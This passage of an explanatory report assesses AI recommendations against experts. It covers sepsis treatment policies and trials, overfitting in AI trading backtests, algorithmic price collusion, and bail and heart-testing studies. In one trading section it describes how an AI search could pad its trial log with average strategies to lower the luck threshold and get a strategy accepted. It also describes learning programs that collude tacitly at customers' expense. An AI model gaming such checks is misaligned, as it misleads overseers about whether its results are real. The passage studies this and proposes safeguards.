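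**Feature importance did not explain the advice.** To show that the recommendations were interpretable, Komorowski and colleagues trained one model to predict when doctors gave each drug and another to predict when the AI would give it. They ranked the variables by their contribution to each model's predictions and found that the AI relied mostly on sensible ones. Jeter and colleagues objected that this does not explain why the AI recommends a particular dose for a particular patient, and Komorowski and colleagues agreed. However, Jeter and colleagues were wrong to say that the two rankings should be essentially identical, since doctors and the AI made different decisions.

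A ranking of variables shows whether each one affects the decision, but not whether it does so in the right direction. Blood pressure would rank just as high for a policy that gave vasopressors only to patients whose pressure was already too high.

**Most patients never received a vasopressor.** Jeter and colleagues took this to mean that nearly two thirds of the patients did not need the AI. Komorowski and colleagues replied that this treats doctors' decisions as the gold standard, when an algorithm might point to treatments that are new or rare. That is a good answer, because no system could improve on practice if every departure counted as an error. They added that the AI mostly recommended low doses of vasopressor, as an alternative to large volumes of fluid. In support, they cited a trial in which giving vasopressors earlier improved "shock control", but this is a short-term measure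 of the kind they had just warned against.

**The results for fluids differed between the two databases.** In MIMIC-III, patients who received much less fluid than the AI recommended died more often. In the Philips database, patients could receive as much as 1.2 liters less than recommended without any visible effect on mortality. Komorowski and colleagues answered that the MIMIC-III test set was small and therefore noisy, and that doctors did not know whether restricting fluids was harmful. They also acknowledged a flaw in the comparison. It averaged the difference in dose over the whole stay, so a patient who received a liter more than recommended and later a liter less counted as a perfect match. These points may explain the discrepancy, but they also make the comparison weak evidence for the AI's fluid doses.

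Finally, Jeter and colleagues asked whether the table of transitions fitted the data. Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy and got a mortality rate of 22.47%, compared with an actual rate of 22.5%. This shows a good fit only for the treatments that doctors usually chose, because the table could be badly wrong about a rarely used treatment without changing the simulated mortality much.

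### Four hazards and a new reward

Three years later, several of the developers added short-term components to the reward after all. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) asked experts to define four decisions likely to be dangerous, then counted how often doctors made them in 984,269 data points from MIMIC-III and how often the AI Clinician would have. In the table, pressures are in mm Hg. Central venous pressure, which doctors measure near the heart, is a rough guide to how full the veins are.

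| Hazard | When it applies | How often doctors did it |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid | Mean arterial pressure below 55 | 53.7% |
| Maximum vasopressor | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | 2.5% |
| No fluid | Mean arterial pressure of 55 or less, central venous pressure of 5 or less | 53.8% |
| Maximum fluid | Mean arterial pressure of 75 or more, central venous pressure of 15 or more, and over 10 liters of fluid already accumulated | 37.4% |

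The original AI Clinician made fewer of these decisions than doctors did in all four situations, although the difference in the third was not statistically significant. In total, doctors made 21,489 and the AI would have made 20,079, or 6.6% fewer.

Festor and colleagues then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, a figure chosen by trial and error. The number of hazardous decisions fell to 18,929, which is still 88% of the doctors' total. The new policy recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, probably to correct low blood pressure that had gone untreated. Adding a neglected concern to the reward therefore changed the policy's behavior in the intended direction, but did not eliminate the hazardous decisions.

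The doctors' choices may not have been mistakes. They gave little or no treatment more than half the time when a patient's pressure was below 55. These patients tended to be less sick by other measures, and Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors may have tolerated the low pressure for that reason. Some patients near the end of life probably remained in the data despite efforts to exclude them. Doctors may also have raised pressure deliberately in some patients, such as those with a certain kind of brain hemorrhage. The hazard count is itself a proxy for safety and is affected by the same gaps in the records.

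The scores from this study are also hard to believe. The original AI policy scored 99.5, the retrained one 90, and the doctors 0. If 100 stands for survival and −100 for death, a score of 0 means about half the patients died, and 99.5 means almost none would have. Only about a fifth of the patients in the original MIMIC-III data died within 90 days. Festor and colleagues did not examine what happened to patients after safe and unsafe decisions. Their study is useful evidence that the AI Clinician avoids some obvious errors, but the four hazards do not cover whether ordinary patients need more vasopressor.

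### Trials of less fluid and earlier vasopressors

Randomized trials avoid the main problem with the records because they assign treatments at random. Three large trials have tested treatment in roughly the direction the AI Clinician favored.

The CLASSIC trial, reported in *Restriction of Intravenous Fluid in ICU Patients with Septic Shock* (Meyhoff, Hjortrup and colleagues, 2022), compared restricted with standard fluids in 1,554 intensive-care patients. In CLOVERS, Shapiro and colleagues assigned 1,563 patients at 60 American centers either to early vasopressors with little fluid or to more fluid first. In ARISE FLUIDS, published in June 2026, Peake and colleagues made a similar comparison among 1,000 emergency patients in three countries and analyzed 963 of them. The table lists the restricted-fluid group first in each pair.

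| Trial | Median fluid, liters | Patients given vasopressors in the first 24 hours | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLASSIC | 1.8 and 3.8 | Trial varied fluid only | 42.3% and 42.1% |
| CLOVERS | 1.3 and 3.4 | 59.0% and 37.2% | 14.0% and 14.9% |
| ARISE FLUIDS | 1.1 and 2.2 | 86.5% and 67.6% | 16.4% and 14.4% |

The fluid figures cover the intensive care stay for CLASSIC and the first 24 hours for the other two. The death figures cover 90 days, but the CLOVERS figure includes only deaths before the patient returned home.

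The main outcome in ARISE FLUIDS was the number of days a patient was alive and out of hospital in the first 90. The median was 76 in both groups, a difference of 0.0 days (95% interval −2.7 to 2.7). The clearest difference was in pulmonary edema, or fluid in the lungs, which affected 0.6% of the vasopressor group and 5.0% of the fluids group. Doctors knew which treatment each patient received, and Peake and colleagues acknowledge that this may have led them to report more edema in the fluids group. But more of the vasopressor group went to intensive care, 76.5% compared with 67.8% of the fluids group.

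Across the three trials, 511 of 2,027 patients given less fluid died, compared with 514 of 2,041 given more, or 25.2% in each group. This total crudely combines somewhat different trials, and the difference between the groups has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points either way. The 10% relative reduction that the Imperial team hoped for would also be about 2.5 points, so the trials can barely rule it out. They do rule out anything close to the near-elimination of deaths that the AI's score implied.

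The trials should also change how we read the earlier evidence. When Komorowski and colleagues defended the AI's fluid advice in 2019, they cited a small pilot of CLASSIC in which the patients' outcomes all pointed to a benefit from fluid restriction. The full trial found no benefit. Shapiro and colleagues note that observational studies had suggested the same benefit before CLOVERS. The AI Clinician learned from similar records, in which doctors tend to give more fluid to sicker patients. The same confounding could have biased both the AI and those studies, so their agreement is weak support for either.

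However, all three trials compared average outcomes under fixed strategies. They did not test doses chosen for each patient, which matters if patients respond differently. Suppose 15% of patients die with standard treatment, and early vasopressors reduce this to 10% in half of patients but raise it to 20% in the other half. A trial would find 15% mortality with either treatment, but a policy that gave early vasopressors only to the patients who benefit would reduce mortality to 12.5%. The AI Clinician could be such a policy.

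The trials show little sign of such differences. Peake and colleagues found no meaningful variation in the treatment's effect on the main outcome by age, sex, source of infection, earlier fluids or two measures of severity. CLOVERS found none in its subgroups either. But these subgroups are broad and their estimates have wide margins of error, while the AI Clinician used 48 variables. It also recommended low-dose vasopressors for patients who were not in shock, whereas these trials enrolled only patients with septic shock or persistently low blood pressure. The results are evidence against a general shift to less fluid and more vasopressor as a way to save lives, but much weaker evidence about whether the AI could identify the patients who would benefit.

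### A narrower question about vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to a single decision. Norepinephrine is the usual first vasopressor for septic shock, and doctors often add vasopressin when norepinephrine is not enough. No trial has established when to add it. The researchers trained a policy to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin, using the records of 3,608 patients in California. They then tested it on the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals.

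The policy would have started vasopressin in 87% of the patients, while doctors started it in 31%. It would also have started it earlier, at a median of four hours after the onset of shock instead of five, and at a lower dose of norepinephrine. When doctors' choices matched the policy, the odds of death in hospital were lower (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91).

OVISS improved on the AI Clinician by using one-hour steps and only two actions, which makes overlap easier to achieve, and by testing the policy in three outside databases. Its reward combined survival with short-term measures, including blood pressure, organ function and norepinephrine dose. Rewarding a lower norepinephrine dose is questionable because vasopressin has some of the same effects. Adding vasopressin therefore tends to lower the norepinephrine dose, and the policy may be rewarded for that whether or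 not the patient benefits. However, the policy also outscored doctors when judged only on mortality.

Confounding remains the larger problem. The researchers calculated an E-value, which measures how strongly a hidden cause would have to be linked to both the treatment and the outcome to explain the whole result. Because death was common, the usual approximation first takes the square root of the odds ratio, which turns 0.81 into a risk ratio of 0.9. Inverting this gives $RR=1.11$, and then

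$$E=RR+\sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}\approx1.46$$

A hidden cause could therefore explain the result if it raised both the chance of agreement with the policy and the chance of survival by a factor of about 1.46. For the weaker end of the interval, 0.91, the same formula gives only 1.27. It is easy to imagine causes this strong. The model did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors removed it, for example by draining an abscess. Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that early vasopressin may also be a sign of closer attention, which could help patients survive.

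They ran two further checks for false associations. In one, they tested whether agreement with the policy predicted death in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered time blocks, and found no clear link. This check could reveal some errors in the analysis, but not the most worrying kind of confounding, because a patient who is sicker than the records show is more likely to die, but no more likely to die in an odd-numbered block than in an even-numbered one.

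The result also depended on the design. With two-hour steps, or with equal weight on each part of the reward, the link with mortality was no longer statistically significant. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.11. An earlier randomized trial found weak evidence ($P=0.10$) that vasopressin helps more in less severe shock, which would fit the policy's advice to start early. OVISS makes a good case for a trial of earlier vasopressin, but until someone runs one, it gives doctors little reason to raise vasopressin use from 31% of patients to 87%.

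### Prospective studies of the AI Clinician

The Imperial team has always said that the AI Clinician needs testing on new patients before doctors use it. For the first prospective study, XP1, the team planned to run the system in "shadow mode" on about 15 patients, so the doctors treating them would not see its advice. XP1's registry entry lists the study as enrolling, but the entry for its successor, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, describes the shadow-mode stage in the past tense.

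XP2 would test whether it is feasible to run the system in real time at the bedside, in preparation for a large randomized trial. It would involve 64 participants, including both patients and doctors, in four London intensive-care units. One copy of the registry entry lists the study as not yet enrolling, and another now lists its status as unknown. Imperial College London last updated the entry in February 2023, when it expected the study to finish that June. Neither copy reports results.

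Rosetrees' *New AI-based system to help treat paediatric patients in intensive care* (2025) describes a related system for children that Imperial researchers are developing with a Californian hospital. For adult sepsis, researchers still rely mainly on old records. In November 2026, *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* reported a policy in which a language model proposes treatments that doctors might plausibly give and a second model picks among them. The policy scored higher than doctors, but the comparison used patient records from MIMIC-III, which the AI Clinician's developers had also used eight years earlier. A recent review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, recommends treating most such results as hypotheses for doctors to consider.

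A trial that could settle the matter would need about 12,000 patients, nearly three times as many as CLASSIC, CLOVERS and ARISE FLUIDS enrolled together. This assumes that a fifth of patients die under ordinary care and that the trial has 80% power to detect a 10% relative reduction in mortality.

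## When do trading profits show skill?

A trading strategy that alarms cautious traders can make money for years even if its designer has discovered nothing. The strategy may be lucky, or it may carry a risk of a large loss that has not happened yet. It may also earn a real profit in a way that harms other people, which the profit figure does not count. Trading strategies still look much easier to judge than sepsis treatments, because their profits can be measured every day and money is what their owners want.

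Daily profits are also very noisy. Traders usually measure performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. To convert a daily ratio to an annual one, they multiply by the square root of the number of trading days in a year, 252. A strategy with an annual ratio of 0.5 has a daily ratio of about 0.03, so a typical day's noise is about 30 times the expected gain.

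After $n$ years, the standard error of an annual ratio is about $1/\sqrt n$, so a true ratio of 0.5 would take 16 years to be two standard errors above zero. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) calculated 95% intervals for AI traders tested for roughly a year each. The median interval was 3.9 units wide, which matches the formula.

### Luck after selection

Suppose a firm tests 1,000 worthless, independent strategies on one year of data. Each strategy's measured ratio is pure error, with a standard deviation of about 1, so the best of them will show an annual ratio of about 3.2. This is another example of the optimizer's curse, and trading firms can easily run searches of this size. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, point out that even a simple trend-following rule has at least five adjustable settings, which makes billions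 of combinations across thousands of securities. A computer can try each one in a backtest, which simulates how a strategy would have done on past prices.

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed comparing the winner with what luck alone would produce. If $N$ independent trials have no skill and their ratios have variance $V$, the best is expected to reach about

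$$SR_0=\sqrt V\left[(1-c)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac1N\right)+c\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac1{Ne}\right)\right]$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, $c$ is about 0.577 and $e$ is about 2.718. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then

$$DSR=\Phi\!\left(\frac{(SR-SR_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1-g_3\,SR+\frac{g_4-1}{4}\,SR^2}}\right)$$

Here $SR$ is the winner's ratio per period (not annualized) and $T$ is the number of returns. The skewness $g_3$ is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and the kurtosis $g_4$ is high when extreme returns are common. Both make the ratio less certain, which the denominator accounts for.

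An annual Sharpe ratio of 3.2 from a single one-year test gives a confidence level of 99.9%. If the same ratio is the best of 1,000 tests, the confidence level is slightly under 50%, and the ratio would have to be about 5 to reach 95%. A confidence level is not the probability that an investment works, and *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists confusing the two as a common error in the field. If good strategies are rare, most of those that reach 95% could still be worthless.

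Besides the winner's returns, the calculation requires the number of trials and the spread of their results, which often only the people who ran the search know. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) therefore takes both from a log of every strategy the search evaluated, not from the researcher's estimate. The threshold can be very high. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), the log held 545 trials and the test lasted 139 days, so luck alone would produce a daily ratio of 0.26, or about 4.1 annualized, and none of the strategies came close to that.

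Counting trials also takes judgment because many are near-copies. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026) found that 100 strategies proposed by a language model amounted to 6 to 8 independent ones. Using 7 instead of 100 in the formula lowers the threshold by about 45%. An overseer may reject a real discovery by counting every near-copy, or accept a lucky strategy by counting too few trials.

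Estimating the probability of backtest overfitting doesn't require a count of the trials, but it does require the full series of returns from every strategy tried, over the same dates. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues divide the dates into, say, 16 blocks. They find the strategy that did best in eight of the blocks and see how it ranks in the other eight, then repeat this for all 12,870 ways of choosing eight blocks from 16. The probability of overfitting is the share of these splits in which the winner falls below the median of all the strategies in the other eight blocks. Picking a strategy at random would give about 50%.

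In one experiment, researchers searched 8,800 versions of a rule that trades on certain days of the month, using 1,000 days of random prices. The best version had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a standard test put the chance that its true ratio was below zero at less than 1%. The probability of overfitting was 55%, so the search did no better than picking a version at random. When they added a real monthly pattern to the prices, the best version had a similar ratio, 1.54, but the probability of overfitting fell to 13%.

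This measure can mislead in both directions. If all the strategies are equally profitable, the winner will often fall below the median. And if every backtest uses the wrong trading costs, the winner may rank well throughout and still lose money. Bailey and colleagues also warn against using the measure to guide the search, because the search would then overfit to it.

Gençay shows how that could happen with the deflated Sharpe ratio. Suppose an AI system must beat the luck threshold, which updates as the system tries more strategies. Adding average strategies raises $N$, which raises the threshold slightly, but it also shrinks $V$, which lowers the threshold more. With the formula above, adding 100 average strategies to an existing 100 lowers the threshold by about 23%. The system could therefore get a strategy accepted by adding average ones to the log. To prevent this, Gençay proposes setting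 a minimum value for $V$ and never letting the threshold fall.

In Gençay's experiments, searches that had to pass such a threshold reported no discovery in 36 of 37 runs. Searches without one reported a winning strategy in all 16 runs. On later data, neither group's strategies did reliably better than zero.

### A loss that has not happened yet

Consider a strategy that gains 1 unit in 99% of months and loses 120 units in the rest. On average it loses

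$$0.01\times120-0.99\times1=0.21$$

units a month. But the chance of no losing month in three years is $0.99^{36}$, or about 70%. Selling insurance against a market crash can produce returns like these. A trader who refuses to do it will look timid for years beside one who does, and most three-year records will favour the second trader.

An overseer who looked only at returns would need decades to tell whether the strategy makes money on average. The strategy breaks even if the chance of the large loss is 1 in 121 each month. To rule out a chance that high with 95% confidence, the overseer would need about 361 months, or 30 years, without such a loss.

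In *The Sharp Razor*, López de Prado (2017) explains that the ordinary Sharpe ratio overstates skill when returns have rare large losses. The deflated Sharpe ratio corrects for this through skewness and kurtosis, but it estimates both from the same return record, so it cannot correct for a large loss that has not happened yet.

A small share of positions can account for most of an AI trader's losses. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) studied 6,400 completed positions, mostly in simulated accounts that traded at live prices. Exchange rules forced 205 of these positions to close because losses had used up the money backing them. Those 205 were 3.2% of the positions but accounted for 74% of gross losses. The agents typically borrowed enough to hold positions worth five times their own stake, whether markets were calm or volatile.

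Managers can also raise a Sharpe ratio deliberately. After a lucky start, for example, a manager can take much less risk for the rest of the year, so that ordinary later returns do little to dilute the early ones. Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, designed a measure that a manager without real information cannot expect to raise by such tactics:

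$$\hat\Theta=\frac{1}{(1-\rho)\,\Delta t}\,\ln\!\left(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\frac{1+r_t}{1+r_{f,t}}\right]^{1-\rho}\right)$$

In this formula, $r_t$ is the return in period $t$, $r_{f,t}$ is the return on a safe asset, and $\Delta t$ is the length of a period in years. The number $\rho$ sets how heavily the measure penalizes risk. The result is roughly the guaranteed extra return that a cautious investor would accept in place of the risky one.

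Suppose that the strategy above starts each month with 200 units of capital, so it either gains 0.5% or loses 60%, and that the safe asset pays nothing. With $\rho=3$, a month with no change contributes 1 to the sum, and a 60% loss contributes $0.4^{-2}$, or 6.25. Over the long run, the measure gives the strategy about −2.1% a month, far worse than its average return of −0.1%. The measure resists manipulation on average, across all the records the strategy might produce, but 70% of three-year records would contain no loss and would score +0.5% a month.

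### Profit that is real but unwanted

The best-known evidence that learning algorithms can profit at others' expense comes from pricing. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two competing firms, each run by a learning program. Each program kept a table of estimates of the long-run profit from each price, given both firms' prices in the previous period, and updated the table from experience. The programs could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate, yet they learned to keep prices high. Their profits were typically 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

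To find out how, the researchers forced one program to cut its price. The other program then cut its own, and over the next several periods both returned to high prices. Cartels deter cheating in the same way, but here no one had made an agreement.

The baseline model shows why the plan works. Each firm earns 0.22 per period at the competitive price of 1.47 and 0.34 at the monopoly price of 1.92. A firm that undercut a rival charging the monopoly price could earn 0.41, but only for one period. It would gain 0.07 at once and then lose 0.11 in each period that both firms spent at the competitive price. With a discount factor of 0.95, one period of punishment is enough to make undercutting unprofitable. Someone scoring the program one period at a time would see it forgo the immediate gain, but doing so increases its long-run profit.

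Customers pay for that gain. If both firms moved from the competitive price to the monopoly price, they would gain 0.23 between them, while customers would lose 0.39. The reward includes only the firm's own profit, so the program has found a better plan from the firm's point of view, but a regulator would say that the objective omits most of the consequences.

These experiments may not reflect real markets. The programs took about 850,000 periods on average to settle on a strategy, which would take more than 2,300 years for a firm that changed its price once a day. A firm could train its program in a simulator first, but the program would then face rivals it had not trained against. The baseline also had stable demand and two identical firms. Adding competitors weakened the effect, with the profit figure falling from about 85% with two firms to 64% with three and 56% with four.

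In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found similar behavior in a simulated financial market. Several learning traders had private information about an asset's value. Each could profit by trading on it, but a large order moves the price and leaves less profit for everyone. The traders all earned more by trading less aggressively than they would have under competition, again without communicating.

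They did so in two ways. In some markets, the traders learned to watch the price. If it moved so far that someone had probably traded aggressively, the others traded aggressively too for a while, which made cheating unprofitable. This works only if random trading is low enough for cheating to show up in the price.

In other markets, the programs all made the same learning mistake. When an aggressive order lost money through bad luck, the program rated such orders poorly and stopped placing them, so it never corrected the rating. If the order was lucky instead, the program tried it again and corrected its estimate. Because the programs shared this bias, they all became too cautious, and they profited from it together. Only the price-watching version is a long-term plan, but in both versions prices reflect less of what informed traders know.

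These are still simulations of simple programs that learn for a very long time in an unchanging market. Real trading firms use varied methods, and a newcomer could trade aggressively and take the profit. The experiments show that collusion without communication is possible, but not how common it is. If it occurred, no correction for luck would expose it, because the profits would continue on new data.

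### Live tests of AI traders

Since 2025, several groups have let language models trade in live markets. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes Alpha Arena, which gave each leading model $10,000 to trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without human help. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Qwen3 Max won the first season with $12,231 and GPT-5 came last with $4,126.

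Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* reported that the season lasted just over two weeks. Over that period, an annualized Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 5, and the best of six independent traders with no skill would show a ratio of about 6, on average. The ranking is therefore almost no evidence of which model trades best. The results are better evidence about risk, because the size of a trader's swings can be measured much sooner than its average return. A model that can lose 59% of its money in two weeks is taking too much risk for most owners, whatever its skill.

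Longer tests help only a little. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) ran 21 models for 50 days. With 50 daily returns, the standard error of the annualized Sharpe ratio is about 2.2, and the best of 21 independent traders with no skill would, on average, have a ratio of about 4.2. *When Agents Trade* (2025) concluded from another live test that such agents can trade profitably, but one agent's return on Tesla shares ranged from −38.72% to 21.91% depending on which language model it used, and no combination of agent and model won consistently.

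Adding more traders does not make up for a short test if they all make the same trades. Barton and colleagues report on 3,505 agents that traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days, and 16.2% of the agents made a profit. In a single hour, 1,544 of the 3,505 bought the same token. In a later 69-day test, the researchers found that treating each position as independent made the margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow. Luck with timing also affected the results. When they ran identical agents on schedules 15 minutes apart, one lost $88 and the other made $21.

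Neither group showed any ability to predict prices. In *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) collected several models' stock picks each day in advance and also found no statistically significant excess returns.

Nobody can repeat a live test, either. Wang instead replayed three periods of the American stock market, showing each headline only after its publication time. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

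Wang then calculated each run's alpha, the return after subtracting what it earned from exposure to the whole market and to common styles of investing. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, and the average was −2.3% a year (95% interval −4.7% to 0.1%). A single run would have needed an alpha of about 14% a year to be significant, so the average is more informative than the individual results. The six models were small or mid-sized, so the test does not cover the strongest models of late 2026.

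Public tests may also miss the best traders. *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It* makes this argument, which is fair because a firm that had found a profitable method would lose money by publishing it. The public evidence is a good reason to doubt an advertised AI trader, but a weaker reason to think that no AI trader has an edge.

### What further checks can reveal

Out-of-sample trading means running a fixed strategy on data that played no part in choosing it. It is good at exposing flaws in the backtest and strategies that were chosen because of lucky results. One flaw is that a language model may have been trained on text about the period in which it is tested. Wang asked one model how individual stocks had moved during 2022, without giving it any data, and its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves. For periods after its training ended, the correlation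 was 0.25, which was not clearly different from zero.

Timing errors can inflate apparent profits just as much. In Wang's 2026 data, a simple rule that traded on company headlines appeared to earn 0.32% per trade when the backtest matched news to prices by date. Some of that news had come out after the market closed. When the rule could trade only after publication, it lost 0.07% per trade.

The cleanest out-of-sample test of a trading strategy uses prices from after the strategy was designed. Bailey and colleagues note that researchers who hold back past data for a final test usually know what happened in that period and may design the strategy to suit it. Trading on new prices avoids this problem, but detecting modest skill takes years, and a strategy prone to rare, large losses will probably pass.

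A stress test can reveal that loss because it examines what the strategy holds, not what it has earned. The overseer asks what the current positions would be worth if the market fell by 20% overnight. Anyone can calculate in advance that a position worth five times the trader's stake loses the whole stake if its price moves 20% the wrong way. A stress test would also reveal the insurance seller's 120-unit loss. But it covers only the events that someone thinks to include, and it doesn't show how likely they are.

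Position limits cap how much a strategy can hold, which reduces the damage it can do while evidence accumulates. They also protect against malfunction. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost $440 million in less than an hour in 2012 when its automated system ran out of control, according to 凤凰网's *散户的外挂来了？* (2026), a Chinese report on amateur AI traders. But limits cannot make a bad strategy good, and the insurance seller still loses money on average at a tenth of the size, only more slowly. Barton and colleagues found a similar result with automatic exits, which closed a position after a fixed gain or loss. These improved results by 0.39% per position, mostly by preventing the worst losses, but none of the 16 exit rules they tried made the agents profitable.

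Limiting the size of a strategy's trades can help show where its profits come from. If the strategy makes money only when its trades are large enough to move prices, its returns should collapse under the limit, and the overseer should ask whether it was manipulating the market. This check would miss the collusion that Dou, Goldstein and Ji describe, because the colluding traders profit by trading too little. To detect that, an overseer would have to examine how the traders respond to one another, as Calvano and colleagues did when they forced one pricing algorithm to cut its price.

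## Do the experts have aims or information that the score leaves out?

When experts depart from the choice a machine rates best, they may be wrong, or they may have aims that the score leaves out or information that the machine lacks. Economists have studied these possibilities most closely in courtrooms and emergency rooms, where a decision depends largely on one prediction and the records cover many thousands of decisions.

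### Bail and the missing outcomes

After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on arrests there between 2008 and 2013 to predict who would miss a court date. Under state law, judges were supposed to consider this risk. Judges had released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and more than half of those released then missed court. In a simulation, using the algorithm to decide whom to release reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or reduced the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in missed dates.

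The records show how released defendants behaved, but not how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. This is the selective labels problem, in which the expert's decision determines which cases have a recorded outcome. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files, and a judge jails the 50 who seem evasive in court. Of the 50 released, 10% miss their court date. An algorithm that uses only the files will predict a 10% risk for all 100. If 40% of the evasive defendants would have missed court, then 25% of the full group would miss court if everyone were released. The judge's impression distorts the prediction just as an unrecorded sign of illness distorts an estimate from hospital records.

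To get around this, Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that New York courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. For example, a lenient judge might release 90 of 100 defendants, of whom 18 miss court, while a strict judge releases 80 of 100, of whom 15 do. The algorithm then picks ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. Because all 90 were released, the records show which of them missed court. If seven of those ten did, 11 of the remaining 80 did too, which is four fewer than under the strict judge at the same release rate. The release rates have to match because any judge can reduce missed court dates by jailing more people.

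In the real data, stricter judges drew the extra people they jailed from across the range of predicted risk, not just from the riskiest defendants whom lenient judges released. If they had followed the algorithm's ranking, the same increase in jailing could have prevented roughly three quarters more missed court dates.

This comparison is convincing about whom to jail next, but it does not test the algorithm alone. The lenient judge has already jailed ten people, perhaps because of something visible only in court, and the algorithm's results partly depend on those choices. The comparison also assumes that strict judges identify those ten as well as lenient judges do. It cannot show what would happen if courts released people whom even lenient judges jail. The simulation estimated this by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar files, so the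 24.7% and 41.9% figures are less reliable than the comparison between judges.

### Were the judges pursuing something else?

Even if the predictions are right, judges may care about more than missed court dates. Kleinberg and colleagues use the term omitted-payoff bias for the error of grading experts on one outcome and counting their pursuit of others as failure. A judge who releases a defendant likely to miss court but jails one likely to commit murder would look incompetent on a score that counts only missed dates.

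The researchers tested the most obvious alternative explanations for the judges' departures from the algorithm. Concern about violence does not explain them, because the algorithm's choices also reduced every category of crime the researchers examined, including violent crime. Racial fairness does not explain them either, because versions of the algorithm that jailed no larger a share of Black and Hispanic defendants kept nearly all of the gain.

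They also trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions from the file, and it did better than the judges. The model leaves out both the judge's mood and anything useful the judge noticed in court, so its success suggests that mood and other noise did more harm than the extra information did good. This result is an average, and some judges may still notice things that matter in some cases.

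The main criticism is that the researchers could test only for aims recorded in the data. One defendant may lose a job because of jail and another may leave children without a carer, and a judge may reasonably take a greater risk to avoid that, but the simulation treats every jailing as equally harmful. The outcome measures are also crude. Someone who forgets a hearing and someone who flees the state both count as missing court, and new arrests depend partly on where the police patrol. These objections could explain some of the smaller disagreements, but not why judges released so many of the riskiest defendants.

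### Heart attacks and errors in both directions

Emergency doctors face a similar choice when a patient might be having a heart attack. A stress test or a catheter examination of the heart's arteries can find a blockage, but both are costly and carry some risk. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, trained an algorithm to predict which patients' tests would lead to treatment, then looked at where doctors' choices differed from the predicted risk.

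They found that doctors tested many patients whose risk was predictably low and left many high-risk patients untested. The tests on low-risk patients rarely revealed anything to treat.

Nobody knows whether an untested patient had a blockage, so selective labels are a problem here too. But untested patients can still have heart attacks, whereas jailed defendants cannot miss court, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer checked what happened to untested patients over the following weeks. If doctors had skipped the test because they could see that these patients were safe, few should have come to harm. But those with high predicted risk died or had heart attacks and other serious heart problems at rates high enough to justify testing under the guidelines. The researchers left out patients who were too frail or ill to benefit from invasive treatment, since doctors had a good reason not to test them.

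A high rate of later harm shows that these patients were at risk, but not that a test would have helped them. To find out whether testing helped, the researchers compared shifts, since some emergency teams test more than others and patients do not choose when to arrive based on who is on duty. High-risk patients who arrived during shifts with more testing were less likely to die. Across all patients, more testing made no clear difference, because most of the extra tests went to people who did not need them.

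Errors in both directions also help rule out some hidden aims. A hospital that profits from tests, or a doctor who fears a lawsuit, would test too many people at every level of risk, and a doctor worried about cost would test too few. None of these motives easily explains testing low-risk patients while sending high-risk ones home untested. Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that doctors use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain.

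### Testing for information the machine lacks

Experts can do worse than an algorithm overall and still know something that is not in its inputs. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test for this in *Auditing for Human Expertise*. It pairs cases with identical inputs and randomly swaps the experts' decisions within each pair. If the experts know nothing beyond those inputs, the swapped decisions should fit the outcomes as well as the real ones did. If swapping usually makes the fit worse, the experts could tell apart cases that the inputs did not distinguish.

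They tried it on 3,617 patients who came to emergency rooms with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors had to decide whom to admit, a decision that could also have been made using a standard risk score based on nine facts about the patient. About 42% of patients turned out to need hospital care, which the researchers defined as urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or readmission within 30 days of being sent home.

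| Rule | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Admitted, of those who needed care | Sent home, of those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
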